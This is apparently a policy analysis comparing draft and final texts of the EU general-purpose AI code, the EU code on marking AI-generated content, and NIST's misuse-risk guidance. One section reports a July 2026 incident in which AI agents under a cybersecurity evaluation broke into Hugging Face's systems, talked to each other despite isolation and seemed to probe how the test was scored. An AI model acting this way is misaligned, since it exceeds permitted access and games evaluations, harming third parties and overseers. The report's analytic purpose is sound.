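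Measure 7.7 of the final text keeps the launch-day deadline and the possible delay of 15 business days for the full report. It also lets providers redact passages where national security laws require it, whereas the third draft called for an unredacted report.

The rules on updating the report became stricter. Some stakeholders had read the second draft as requiring a new version every six months, and in the third draft the chairs asked for one only after a material change in the risks. The final text keeps that requirement and adds a six-month one. A provider must send an update for its most capable models at least every six months unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is "similarly safe" for every identified risk.

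The deadlines normally give the Office about a week to read the Framework before a new model launches, but the Framework does not contain that model's results.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have given the Office much more information. Providers would have sent it an assessment within four weeks of notifying it that a model met the threshold for systemic risk. The assessment would have included forecasts of the model's abilities, any available test results, planned safeguards and the risks that might arise during development. If those risks were significant and the situation changed, providers would have sent updates at set milestones, at most once every 12 weeks. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this sharing of information before release, but the final text has no equivalent.

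### The same report for managers and officials

Sub-Measure 13.8 of the first draft required any report that a signatory shared with the AI Office to be "the same as what is used internally" for a launch decision. This was meant to prevent a company from using a frank document to make the decision and then sending the regulator a more reassuring one.

The chairs dropped the rule from the second draft after some respondents called it onerous and harmful to internal decision-making. The chairs suggested, for example, that legal departments might demand strict approval before letting staff research systemic risks. Instead of the rule, the chairs asked for the reasoning and information a provider used to justify its decision.

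The concern is plausible, because a lawyer who knows that a regulator will read the managers' report has a reason to control what goes into it, and the surest way to keep a finding out is to avoid looking for it. But the chairs presented this only as a possibility and cited no company where it had happened.

The rule was also narrower than the objection implies. It covered only the formal report, not research notes, messages or early tests, so a researcher could have pursued a suspicion for weeks without producing anything subject to it. The lawyers would have had most reason to intervene when a finding was about to reach the decision-makers, which is also when a regulator would most want to know about it.

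The incentive remained after the rule was removed. Under the final text, a Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Providers must also keep track of key decisions in case the Office asks about them. The chairs kept these duties even though they also give a legal department that fears damaging findings a reason to discourage research.

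A better argument against Sub-Measure 13.8 is that companies could have evaded it. Executives could have decided after a slide presentation and a conversation, then formally approved a carefully worded report. The Office would have received the same report as the executives without learning what had persuaded them.

Even so, the rule would sometimes have revealed something useful. Suppose a safety team writes, in the report that managers use, that it had only four days for testing and that two of its five reviewers oppose the release. Under the first draft, the Office would have read those sentences. Measure 7.2 of the final text requires the provider to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to describe how it reached its decision, but the provider could describe the procedure without mentioning the two reviewers. The random samples would help officials check the test results,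 but not discover that the company's own experts disagreed about them.

In the third draft, the chairs limited the required reasoning to whether the safeguards were adequate, because commenters had pointed out that many other factors influence a launch. The chairs could instead have kept a narrower rule, under which providers passed on whatever the decision-makers had been told about risk but left out legal advice and commercial plans.

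### What providers must publish

The first draft committed signatories to publishing their Frameworks and reports, with redactions where disclosure would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Providers objected that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act.

In the second draft, the chairs accepted "similar documents" instead, such as the model cards and system cards that companies often release with a new model to describe its abilities and tests. They also presented the redaction of commercial information as a concession, but the first draft had allowed it in almost the same words, so the only real concession was accepting substitute documents. Two of the KPIs that the chairs later removed would have set deadlines of five days after release for the Model Report and 15 working days after the AI Office received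 a Framework.

The third draft made a larger change by having signatories publish information only "where necessary" to assess and reduce systemic risk. The chairs said this matched the Act better, and their legal point is reasonable. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't mention publishing reports, so a code based on it can most easily justify publication as a way of reducing risk.

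They also noted that publication was already common in the industry. If so, the duty would have required little extra from most providers and mattered mainly for a company that stopped publishing, perhaps because its latest results were embarrassing.

The final text keeps the condition and calls for only summaries. The condition is difficult to apply honestly because a provider has to judge, before outsiders have seen anything, whether they would notice something it has missed. A provider that is confident in its own tests will tend to think publication unnecessary.

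Samwald and colleagues lengthened how long providers must keep records for the AI Office. The third draft required providers to keep documents for 12 months after a model's retirement, and the final text requires ten years from its launch.

### Fixed deadlines for serious incidents

In the first draft, the chairs repeated the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In the second, they explained that whether a delay is undue depends on how serious the incident is, whether it is still going on and whether the AI Office or others can respond. Neither draft set a deadline in days.

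Deadlines first appeared in the third draft, and they survived into Measure 9.3 of the final text with a few changes.

| Result of the model's involvement | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
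| Grave physical injury that is not fatal | 10 days | 15 days |
| Other serious harm to health, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are the deadlines for an initial report on what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. A full analysis of the cause can follow. In the final text, the period begins when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. Providers can miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

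Suppose a provider learns on Monday 1 June that criminals used its model to shut down part of a power grid irreversibly. It must send the initial report by Wednesday 3 June and an update by 1 July, because updates are due at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 20 July, by taking corrective measures and dealing with the related risks, its final report is due by 18 September, 60 days later.

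The final text is stricter than the third draft about uncertain cases. In the third draft, a suspected link between the model and the harm was enough to require a report for injuries and most other damage, but not for attacks on infrastructure or cybersecurity incidents. The final text requires a report for all of them on reasonable suspicion. The wording remains awkward, because a provider that only suspects a link could argue that it is not yet "aware" of one and that its two-day reporting period has not begun.

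Samwald and colleagues also deleted the word "immediately", which came before every deadline in the third draft. This probably changes little, because Commitment 9 still rules out undue delay. A provider that has all the facts on the first day should not wait until the tenth to report.

The chairs made the incident-reporting duty more exact in the same draft where they removed the KPIs. According to their note, stakeholders broadly agreed that incident reporting was important and that its timelines needed clarifying. The chairs also had a legal model in Article 73 of the Act, which sets deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A deadline leaves providers free to choose their methods, so Microsoft's complaint that targets for research hours would lock in current techniques does not apply.

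Providers can still avoid a deadline by deciding that an incident was not serious or that their model played no part in it. Incident records help officials check such decisions later. The second draft required providers to keep these records for 12 months. Stakeholders called this too short, so the chairs raised it to 36 months in the third draft, and the final text requires five years.

### Whistleblowing

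Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported. The first draft committed signatories to set up whistleblowing channels and "appropriate" protections, but the only specific step it listed was telling employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed.

Various stakeholders wanted the code to repeat the main duties of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive. The chairs added these duties to the second draft for companies with more than 50 employees. These companies would provide confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months, keep records, explain the procedures and protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Six KPIs added details such as anonymous reporting and yearly awareness campaigns.

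Other stakeholders then warned that a summary of the Directive might differ from the Directive and create legal uncertainty. In the third draft, the chairs moved the reference to a proposed recital and kept a short Commitment of their own. It said signatories would not retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and would remind workers at least once a year of any mailbox for such information. Marcus thought the chairs appeared to have cut back the protections.

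Her concern about the length of the list was justified, but larger companies lost little, because the Directive binds them whether or not a code repeats it. The short Commitment also covered companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the Directive did not.

The final text weakened the promise of non-retaliation. The chairs moved it to Measure 8.3, where it is one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture, and made it optional, because providers do not have to show every example. The final text also omits the mailbox. Another of the seven examples is an annual reminder to workers of the company's own whistleblower policy.

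The example is broader than the promise it replaced because it protects anyone who learned of the danger through work for the company, which would include contractors. But the person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

The loss matters most when no one has broken the law. Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements. An engineer who tells the AI Office that a model is more dangerous than its tests suggest may not be reporting an infringement, so the Directive might not protect them. The third draft's promise covered information about systemic risks, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

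### Adequacy and adherence assessments

Torchio and Goodger of the European Policy Centre wrote that the final text had removed whistleblower protection and adequacy assessments. They were largely right about whistleblower protection but wrong about adequacy assessments.

An adequacy assessment asks whether a provider's Framework is good enough for its models, and an adherence assessment asks whether the provider has followed it. The first draft required both once a year, with the results going to the provider's board. In the second draft, the chairs required providers to assess adequacy at least every six months and adherence six months after each launch, and to send the adequacy assessment to the AI Office within five business days.

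Providers complained that the requirements, especially the adherence assessment and the fixed intervals, created too much paperwork for too little benefit. The chairs removed the separate adherence assessment from the third draft, but providers still had to cover adherence when they updated a Model Report.

Measure 1.3 of the final text includes both assessments under the name "Framework assessment". A provider must carry one out every 12 months after a launch, or sooner if it has reason to think that its Framework is no longer adequate or that it is no longer following the Framework. It must record every departure from the Framework, with the reasons, and plan remedies if this could happen again. These adherence requirements are more demanding than those in the third draft.

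The chairs did drop the duty to send the assessment to the AI Office. Measure 1.4 requires providers to share the Framework and any updates, but not the assessment behind them. If a company finds that it broke its own rules three times but concludes that the rules themselves are adequate, it has no update to share. The Office would probably learn of the breaches only if it asked for the records.

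Commitment 8 contains little of this duty. For smaller companies, it mentions board approval of the Framework assessment as one way to provide risk assurance.

### Models used only inside the company

Labs often use a model themselves before selling it, and they may never sell it. An unreleased model can still be dangerous, because someone could steal it or it could act outside its developers' control. But labs train many experimental models and discard most of them, so reporting every one would overwhelm the AI Office with reports.

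The first draft had the widest coverage. Signatories would write a report for any model with systemic risk that they "develop", and send it before the decision it concerned. Under Sub-Measure 20.4, they would also tell the Office if they had strong reason to believe that substantial systemic risk might materialise. The second draft mentioned such warnings only in the introduction to Commitment 19, with no Measure to implement them, and the third omitted them.

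The second draft was inconsistent about internal use. Providers would assess a model's risks before deploying it internally and at least every six months afterwards, and document the first assessment in a Model Report. But Commitment 5 required Model Reports only for models on the EU market. A provider also did not have to notify the Office of a model if it had strong reason to believe it would not sell the model in the EU.

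In the third draft, the chairs asked providers only to consider notifying the Office of such models when they put one into significant internal use or when its sole purpose was to develop another model for sale. The final text omits even this weak duty.

Samwald and colleagues instead strengthened the duties that providers carry out themselves, such as the ban on using a model with unacceptable risks. When a provider launches a model, its Model Report must describe how the provider has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

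Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, lets its researchers use it from February and launches it in October. Under the first draft, the Office should have received a report before the lab decided to let its researchers use the model. Under the final text, the Office receives the Model Report in October, eight months after the researchers started using the model. If the lab never launches the model, no Model Report is due.

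### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The research group METR investigated the case in August and found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI has signed the code, but the incident is hard to classify because the agents caused it during a test, not while serving a customer.

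| Text | Would the AI Office have received a report? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Probably, as a serious incident, a near-miss or a warning of substantial systemic risk | Without undue delay for an incident; no deadline for a warning |
| Second draft | Yes, if the break-in met the Act's definition of a serious incident; otherwise the draft only encouraged a report | Without undue delay, especially if the attack was continuing |
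| Third draft | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity incident | Within 5 days of OpenAI learning of the incident |
| Final text | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days of OpenAI learning that its model was involved |

The code would probably have required OpenAI to report the intrusion, but the Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms that does not include a break-in. The code's final text gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion did no serious harm and that no report was due.

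The opposite reading, that a cybersecurity breach counts even if it causes none of the other harms, is more convincing. Samwald and colleagues gave breaches a separate deadline and expressly included cyberattacks. The other harms already have their own deadlines, so this one would have little purpose if a breach counted only when it also caused one of them.

The starting point of the five days could have mattered in practice. If Hugging Face had noticed an unknown intruder and announced it, OpenAI might have known of the incident well before connecting it with its own agents. The period could arguably have begun with the announcement under the third draft, but under the final text it would have begun only when OpenAI made that connection. A company that watches its test environments less closely may therefore have more time to report.

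The case for reporting is somewhat weaker if the agents ran on an unreleased model. Commitment 9 covers the "entire model lifecycle", which a recital confirms includes development before a model goes on the market. But a company that never intended to sell the model in the EU could argue that neither the Act nor the code applied. The first draft's duty to warn of substantial systemic risk would have suited such a case better, because it did not depend on a launch or on prior harm.

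The break-in might also have required OpenAI to update the Model Report for a model already on sale, but an unreleased model would not have had one.

Even a clear failure to report in July would have had few immediate consequences, because the Commission's enforcement powers were not due to start until August.

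## The EU code on marking AI-generated content

In autumn 2025, a few months after the GPAI code was finished, the EU began work on a second AI code, which covers AI-generated images, audio, video and text. A different group of experts drafted it under a different article of the AI Act. They too turned many of the first draft's commitments into suggestions, while making several of the remaining ones more precise.

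### Article 50 and the drafting process

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and image apps, not to the models inside them. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate content must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Under Article 50(4), deployers (the organisations and professionals who use such systems) must disclose deep fakes. These are AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

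The AI Office appointed six independent experts to write the code. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on marking, and Anja Bechmann the group on visible labels. The seven-month process began on 5 November 2025 (Liebermann, 2025, *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice On Transparency*). The first draft appeared on 17 December, the second on 5 March 2026 and the final text on 10 June. The chairs therefore kept to their timetable and finished more than seven weeks before the duties took effect.

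The chairs drew on 187 written submissions and three workshops for the first draft, and reported hundreds of participants. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, gives "over 187 participants", probably because the Commission confused submissions with people.

### Why one technique is not enough

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, stating, for example, that an AI system made the image. The provider signs the record with a secret key, so software can detect changes to it. But the record is separate from the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it.

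To add an invisible watermark to an image, the provider's software slightly changes many pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. The watermark is part of the image and can survive a screenshot, but an attacker may be able to remove it by having another AI model redraw the image, or copy the watermark onto a genuine photo to make the photo look fake. To watermark text, the software influences the choice of words, but short passages have too few words to hold a reliable pattern. The final code exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

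A fingerprint is a short description of an image that the provider stores when it generates the image. The provider can later compare a suspicious image with its stored fingerprints, even if someone has removed every mark from the file. But this requires a large and growing database, which covers only the provider's own output. For text, a provider can keep a log of complete copies, but this reduces privacy more than storing fingerprints does.

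Forensic detection looks for traces that AI generators leave in their output, so it needs no mark or stored copy. The chairs judged in the final text that this method was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

Marks are also of little use without detectors, and a detector for one company's watermark usually can't read another's. For these reasons, the chairs concluded in both drafts that no single technique met the Act's requirements of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. The final text limits this conclusion to most cases.

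### The three texts compared

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, including signed metadata and a watermark | At least two, plus a publicly readable watermark for images, audio and video | At least two; one for plain text and some closed products |
| Fingerprints or logs | Required where other layers fall short | Optional | Optional, and never enough alone |
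| Forensic detection | Required of model providers | Optional | Optional |
| History of edits | Required, including human edits | Encouraged | Encouraged, for AI edits |
| Detector | Free interface or public tool | Free interface or public tool | Free, and public if the public may see the content; some smaller providers may charge heavy users |
| Proof of robustness | Tests against common edits and attacks | Same, plus an attack success rate | Tests using the same error rates for edits and attacks |
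| Downloadable models | Watermark built into the weights | No special measure | No special measure |
| Option to add a visible label in AI tools | Required, on by default | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Visible label | Common icon with two categories | The letters "AI"; EU icon optional | The letters "AI"; EU icon optional, in three versions |

### Why so much became optional

The final text labels five measures and one sub-measure for providers as optional. The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) would have committed signatories to the counterpart of each. The chairs made all six optional in the second draft.

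In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) gave one general reason for the changes: they had made voluntary whatever went beyond the Act's obligations. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) added that the new draft gave signatories more flexibility and reduced their compliance burden. The chairs credited feedback from industry, academia, civil society, member states and members of the European Parliament, but did not say who had asked for which change. Nor did they explain individual measures as the GPAI chairs often had.

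The legal reason is convincing for the history of edits, because providers can make AI output recognisable, as Article 50(2) requires, without recording every human and AI step that led to it. It is less convincing for fingerprints, because the Act requires robust marking as far as this is technically feasible, and the first draft required fingerprints or logs only where the other layers fell short. The chairs had better reasons in the text of the measure, which lists privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of running such databases at scale.

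WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works with video, objected to making the history of edits optional. It argued that the chairs had given up transparency about AI tools to protect people's privacy, when they could have had both. It wanted providers to record which tools and models had changed a file, in what order, and to protect information about people by default.

WITNESS did not get a compulsory history, but the final text comes close to its request on privacy. WITNESS had proposed keeping personal information out of metadata unless it was strictly necessary or the user chose to include it. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) encourages providers to add richer metadata without privacy-sensitive information, unless that information is "strictly necessary" or an end-user requests it. The similarity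 suggests the submission had some influence, though others may have asked for the same thing.

Providers that want to record more metadata can use existing formats. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, interprets the final text as encouraging publishers who add richer metadata to put it in C2PA manifests. C2PA is a widely used format for signed records of a file's origin.

### Downloadable models

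Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can usually switch off a separate program that adds watermarks. The first draft would therefore have required signatories that release such models to train a watermark into the weights. This would also have helped companies building products on those models meet their own duties.

After the chairs dropped the measure from the second draft, WITNESS urged them to restore it. It argued that people who use downloadable models informally are never required to mark content, and that some of them deliberately spread disinformation. It proposed that developers mark the original model, that anyone who adapts it preserve the mark where feasible, and that hosting platforms check for it.

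The best technical reply is in the first draft's glossary, which calls the security of such a watermark "inherently limited" because the key needed to produce it has to come with the model, at least implicitly. A skilled propagandist could study the model and try to remove the watermark. WITNESS's argument is stronger for casual users, who would probably leave the watermark in place. That would still identify many images, but it would do little against the people WITNESS was most worried about.

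The legal objection is also stronger here than for fingerprints, because Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems, and a downloadable model on its own may not be a system. WITNESS considered the measure within the law's scope. The final text only encourages model providers to add watermarks. They may, however, sign the code voluntarily, and its commitments then apply to their models as appropriate.

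Even a provider that releases a complete system for people to run themselves need not protect its signing keys where local use makes this impossible. Someone could then extract a key and sign false records.

### Detectors and tests

The final text kept the duty to provide a detector and made it more detailed. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations always get free, unlimited access. Providers must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it, and any replacement detector must still recognise older marks.

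For plain text, providers may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts, because unreliable results could mislead people. This is sensible if public access would lead teachers to accuse students on the basis of a weak signal. But the final text also dropped the first draft's requirement that all detection results include confidence scores, so even experts may not learn how certain a result is.

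The chairs made a larger change to how detectors work together. In the second draft, they required a publicly readable watermark that would direct people to the right provider's detector. They dropped this requirement from the final text but set a deadline of 2 February 2027 for providers to adopt at least one of four solutions:

- a standard way for other software to send queries to the provider's detector
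- a publicly readable signpost in the content, much like the second draft's extra watermark
- a detector shared by a group of signatories and open to others
- another solution that works comparably well

Providers gained a choice of method, but they also got a date by which they must have something in place.

The final text drops the attack success rate from the tests, but little is lost because providers must still measure detection errors after attacks as well as after ordinary edits. If attackers removed the watermark from 300 of 1,000 images, the provider would have reported an attack success rate of 30% under the second draft. Under the final text, it would find that its detector missed 30% of the images. However, none of the three texts sets a maximum for either rate, and providers may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

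WITNESS wanted providers to publish summaries of their test results. The final text only requires them to give documentation to the authorities on reasoned request, so outsiders may never see the 30% figure.

### Visible labels and the EU icon

The first draft divided content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" and required deployers to show the category in a common icon. Its examples of AI assistance included removing background noise so that an interviewee seemed to be somewhere else. The chairs removed these categories in the second draft and let deployers design their own labels, as long as the letters "AI" were the main element.

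WITNESS called the result "the worst of both worlds" because deployers would still label content as generated or manipulated, but without shared definitions. Two platforms could label the same picture differently. The concern was reasonable, but the second draft suggested that deployers add this wording where appropriate and did not require it.

The final text provides three free EU icons: one for generated content, one for modified content and a basic one with only the letters "AI". In user tests in several member states, people noticed and understood icons better when they included explanatory words. The chairs still left the wording optional, so a deployer who is unsure which word applies can use the basic icon.

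Publishers gained more from a change to the rules on AI-written text. Under the first draft, they could leave an editor-reviewed article unlabelled only if they recorded the date of the review and the approved version. The final text requires no record of individual reviews, and media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. This saves newsrooms paperwork but makes it harder for an authority to check whether anyone reviewed a particular article.

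### An example: one image after cropping and re-upload

Suppose an advertising agency uses a signatory's app to make a realistic picture of a flooded railway station. The agency adds an "AI" icon in the top right corner and posts the picture online. Someone else crops out the icon and uploads the picture to a social network that deletes metadata.

| Stage | What could identify it under the first draft | What could identify it under the final text |
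|---|---|---|
| The agency posts the picture | Icon, signed metadata, watermark and possibly a fingerprint | Icon, signed metadata, watermark and a fingerprint if the provider chose to store one |
| Someone crops it | Watermark, and possibly metadata or a fingerprint | Same, with the fingerprint at the provider's choice |
| The network deletes the metadata | Watermark and possibly a fingerprint | Watermark, and a fingerprint if stored |
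| Someone prints and scans it | Possibly the watermark or a fingerprint; printing was not among the listed edits | Watermark, as far as technically feasible, and a fingerprint if stored |
| Someone has another AI model redraw it to remove the watermark | Possibly a fingerprint or forensic detection | Possibly nothing |

Both the first draft and the final text include cropping among the edits that a watermark should withstand, so the cropped picture should still be recognisable as AI-generated. A viewer would still need to find the right detector. Under the first draft, providers could have put directions to the detector in the metadata, but the network deleted the metadata. The final text's interoperability solutions should make the detector easier to find from February 2027.

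The first draft and the final text differ most on content that has lost its watermark. The first draft would have required fingerprints or logs where the other marks proved inadequate, and forensic detection from providers whose models others could build on. The final text requires neither.

The first draft required signatories to preserve existing detectable marks when their AI tools edited a picture. The final text requires only best efforts to preserve metadata, and it only encourages platforms to keep metadata. Someone who crops the labelling icon out of a picture may have no duty to restore it, since the labelling rules bind only deployers that have signed the code.

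### Signatories and the delayed start

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the deployers include Getty Images and Lufthansa. The European Commission explains that organisations can sign either section but can't choose individual commitments within it.

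The duty to mark content applied from 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the same requirements.

The Commission and the AI Board have assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can rely on it. xAI, whose chatbot Grok produced the sexualised images described earlier, is not on the list of signatories and has to show in some other way that its marking is good enough.

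## US and UK guidance revised after public comment

The EU needed companies to sign its two codes, so a provider that disliked a draft could threaten not to sign. Officials who write guidance don't face that threat, because nobody signs guidance. In 2024, US and UK officials each published draft guidance on AI, took public comments and revised the text. Those in the US added a lot of explanation but loosened several of their firmest recommendations, while those in the UK added a principle.

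### NIST's two drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency that publishes technical guidance but cannot fine anyone who ignores it. In July 2024, its U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. The draft covered misuse risk, meaning the risk that someone deliberately uses such a model to cause harm, for example by developing a biological weapon, but it did not cover accidents.

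The institute set seven objectives, such as measuring misuse risk, and suggested 21 practices for meeting them. For each practice, it listed recommendations and records that could show what a developer had done.

Comments closed on 9 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines*. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out four months later with the same seven objectives, slightly reworded, and 20 practices. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts and lists five main changes: more detail on evaluating models, new appendices on cyber and on chemical and biological misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, better treatment of open models,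 and advice for companies other than the original developer.

NIST did not say who asked for which change. Its list also omits most of the recommendations that NIST loosened, and readers can find those only by comparing the two drafts.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting capabilities | Estimate them before development | Same, with more kinds of evidence | Strengthened |
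| Unacceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat | Match safeguards to expected capabilities | Thresholds dropped |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outsiders | Consider independence among other factors | Narrowed |
| Securing weights | Halt development if the risk of theft is too high | Same, without a threshold; security standards named | Kept in part |
| Delaying release | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay | Narrowed |
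| Reports from people who notice a problem | Protect employees and contractors | Accept reports from the public too | Strengthened |
| Reports to incident databases | Incidents and hazards | Misuse incidents | Narrowed |

Both drafts are voluntary, so these labels describe changes in advice, not in duties. Companies still had reason to care about the wording, because a recommendation could later become a legal requirement. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, pointed out that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado.

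### Predicting dangerous capabilities

Under both drafts, developers should estimate a model's abilities before building it, by comparing it with similar existing models. In the second draft, this became the first practice, ahead of listing how criminals or hostile states might misuse the model. That order makes sense, since a developer can't list plausible misuses without some idea of what the model can do.

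The U.S. AI Safety Institute also widened the range of evidence it recommends developers gather. They should find out how often people have misused comparable models and how well safeguards have worked, as well as how those models score in tests. If a forecast is uncertain, the institute recommends that developers consider testing the new model more often during development and planning more safeguards.

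The suggested records became less useful for judging forecasts. The first draft paired a developer's forecast with later measurements of the finished model, so a reader could see how far off the forecast had been. The second draft listed those measurements under a different practice and suggested comparing predictions with results only for the older models, where the information is accessible.

The institute made a larger change to what developers do with a forecast. The first draft recommended that they define a risk threshold for each threat, meaning a level of risk they would not accept. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued that risk estimates were still too unreliable to base release decisions on. It proposed that developers also set capability thresholds and release a model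 that crossed one only with adequate safeguards in place.

The second draft follows half of this advice. It recommends that developers match safeguards to expected capabilities, but not that they set in advance the capability level at which a safeguard becomes necessary. It removed the old thresholds without adding the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues had proposed using alongside them.

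Other commenters questioned whether the necessary science existed. SIIA wanted NIST to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance for it was available. The institute instead added a footnote to the second draft acknowledging that developers might not yet be able to fully achieve some objectives. The concession was modest but accurate, since the institute itself describes methods for testing safeguards as nascent.

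### Two opposed comments on red-teaming

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft told developers to "rely on" outside experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer" when using red teams to attack a model's safeguards (Practice 4.2).

BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked NIST to "recognize the reliability of AI red teaming performed by in-house teams" (BSA, 2024). It accepted that outside specialists could help with subjects such as biological weapons, but thought a company's own staff could assess many other risks. It also warned that red-teaming was expensive for small companies.

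Two civil society organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society (2024), asked NIST to advise developers to "include subject matter experts in their red teaming exercises". More generally, they wanted social scientists, public health experts and advocacy groups involved throughout a model's life.

The second draft follows BSA on the point that mattered most to companies. It recommends that developers choose a red team based on its ability to do the job, "considering factors such as" expertise, independence, diversity of perspectives and lack of conflicting incentives. A developer could choose an expert internal team and still follow the recommendation. The two civil society organisations got expertise and diversity mentioned, but an in-house team can have both.

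The second draft also changed the burden of proof. In the first draft, a developer that considered misuse unlikely had to support that claim by verifying that a well-resourced red team had failed to misuse the model. In the second, the developer should evaluate whether such a team can succeed. The test may be the same, but the first draft made the claim of safety depend on the red team's failure.

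Companies wanted more detail on some points. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the first draft lacked specific guidance on how to conduct red-teaming, and the trade association ITI asked for more technical guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*. The institute responded by advising developers to give the red team a measure of success and to consider testing the model with and without its safeguards. It also added an appendix comparing kinds of tests, from written questions to experiments in which novices carry out laboratory work with a model's help.

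The two kinds of comment are compatible. Technical detail helps a company run its own tests, while a requirement for independence reduces its control over them.

### Securing weights and delaying release

NIST changed the first draft's objective on "model theft" to one on "unauthorized access (if necessary)". The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, had objected that theft is hardly a danger for a model that anyone may download, and wanted NIST to limit the emphasis on confidentiality to proprietary models. The new heading addresses this objection, but the first draft had already called for protection against theft only where necessary to manage misuse.

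The security advice became more specific. The second draft names two sets of NIST guidance, Special Publication 800-53 and the Secure Software Development Framework, and suggests requiring two people to approve access to the weights. The Chamber had listed the Secure Software Development Framework among the standards it thought the first draft ignored. It had also listed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, although the first draft explicitly built on it. Neither draft sets a fixed security level like the one the GPAI chairs adopted and later removed.

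The institute kept the advice to halt development in its second draft. The first draft had a separate practice under which developers would estimate the risk of theft before building a more capable model, and adjust or stop the work until that risk fell within their thresholds. The institute merged this into the general practice on security, which is why the second draft has 20 practices instead of 21. Under the second draft, developers should still "adjust or halt further development" if they learn of an increased risk, until they have managed it adequately.

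The first draft's advice on release was more contentious. It advised developers to pursue only deployments "where misuse risk is adequately managed", and otherwise to decide whether to modify, delay or cancel them. SIIA called this objective extremely difficult for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for one that releases open models. It predicted that people would expect companies to reduce the possibility of harm to zero. This prediction overstated the problem, because the draft let each company use its own risk tolerance, which SIIA acknowledged.

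In the second draft, a developer that cannot manage the risk adequately should consider modifying or delaying the release, and the word "canceled" no longer appears. An appendix on safeguards changed less. Both drafts list stopping development as an option for a model with significant misuse risk, but the second replaces not developing the model at all with delaying its development.

The institute also redefined the margin of safety. In the first draft, this was the gap between a model's estimated risk and the most risk the company would tolerate. If a company scored risk from 0 to 20, would tolerate 10 and estimated 7 for a new model, it had a margin of 3 and could ask whether that was enough. In the second draft, the margin is the gap between the estimated risk and the real-world risk. The company should allow for the true figure being, say, 9, but the practices no longer include setting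 a limit, such as the 10 in this example. Its records should still show that the release was within its tolerance, even though it may not have defined one.

### Marginal risk

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model adds little risk if it gives a criminal instructions they could find through a web search.

The idea already had support within the government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), NIST's sister agency in the Commerce Department, had used it in a July 2024 report on open models. The AI Alliance and SIIA both urged NIST to do the same, and *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2024), a submission from a technology think tank, also pointed to NTIA's approach. NIST may have wanted to match NTIA as much as to satisfy commenters.

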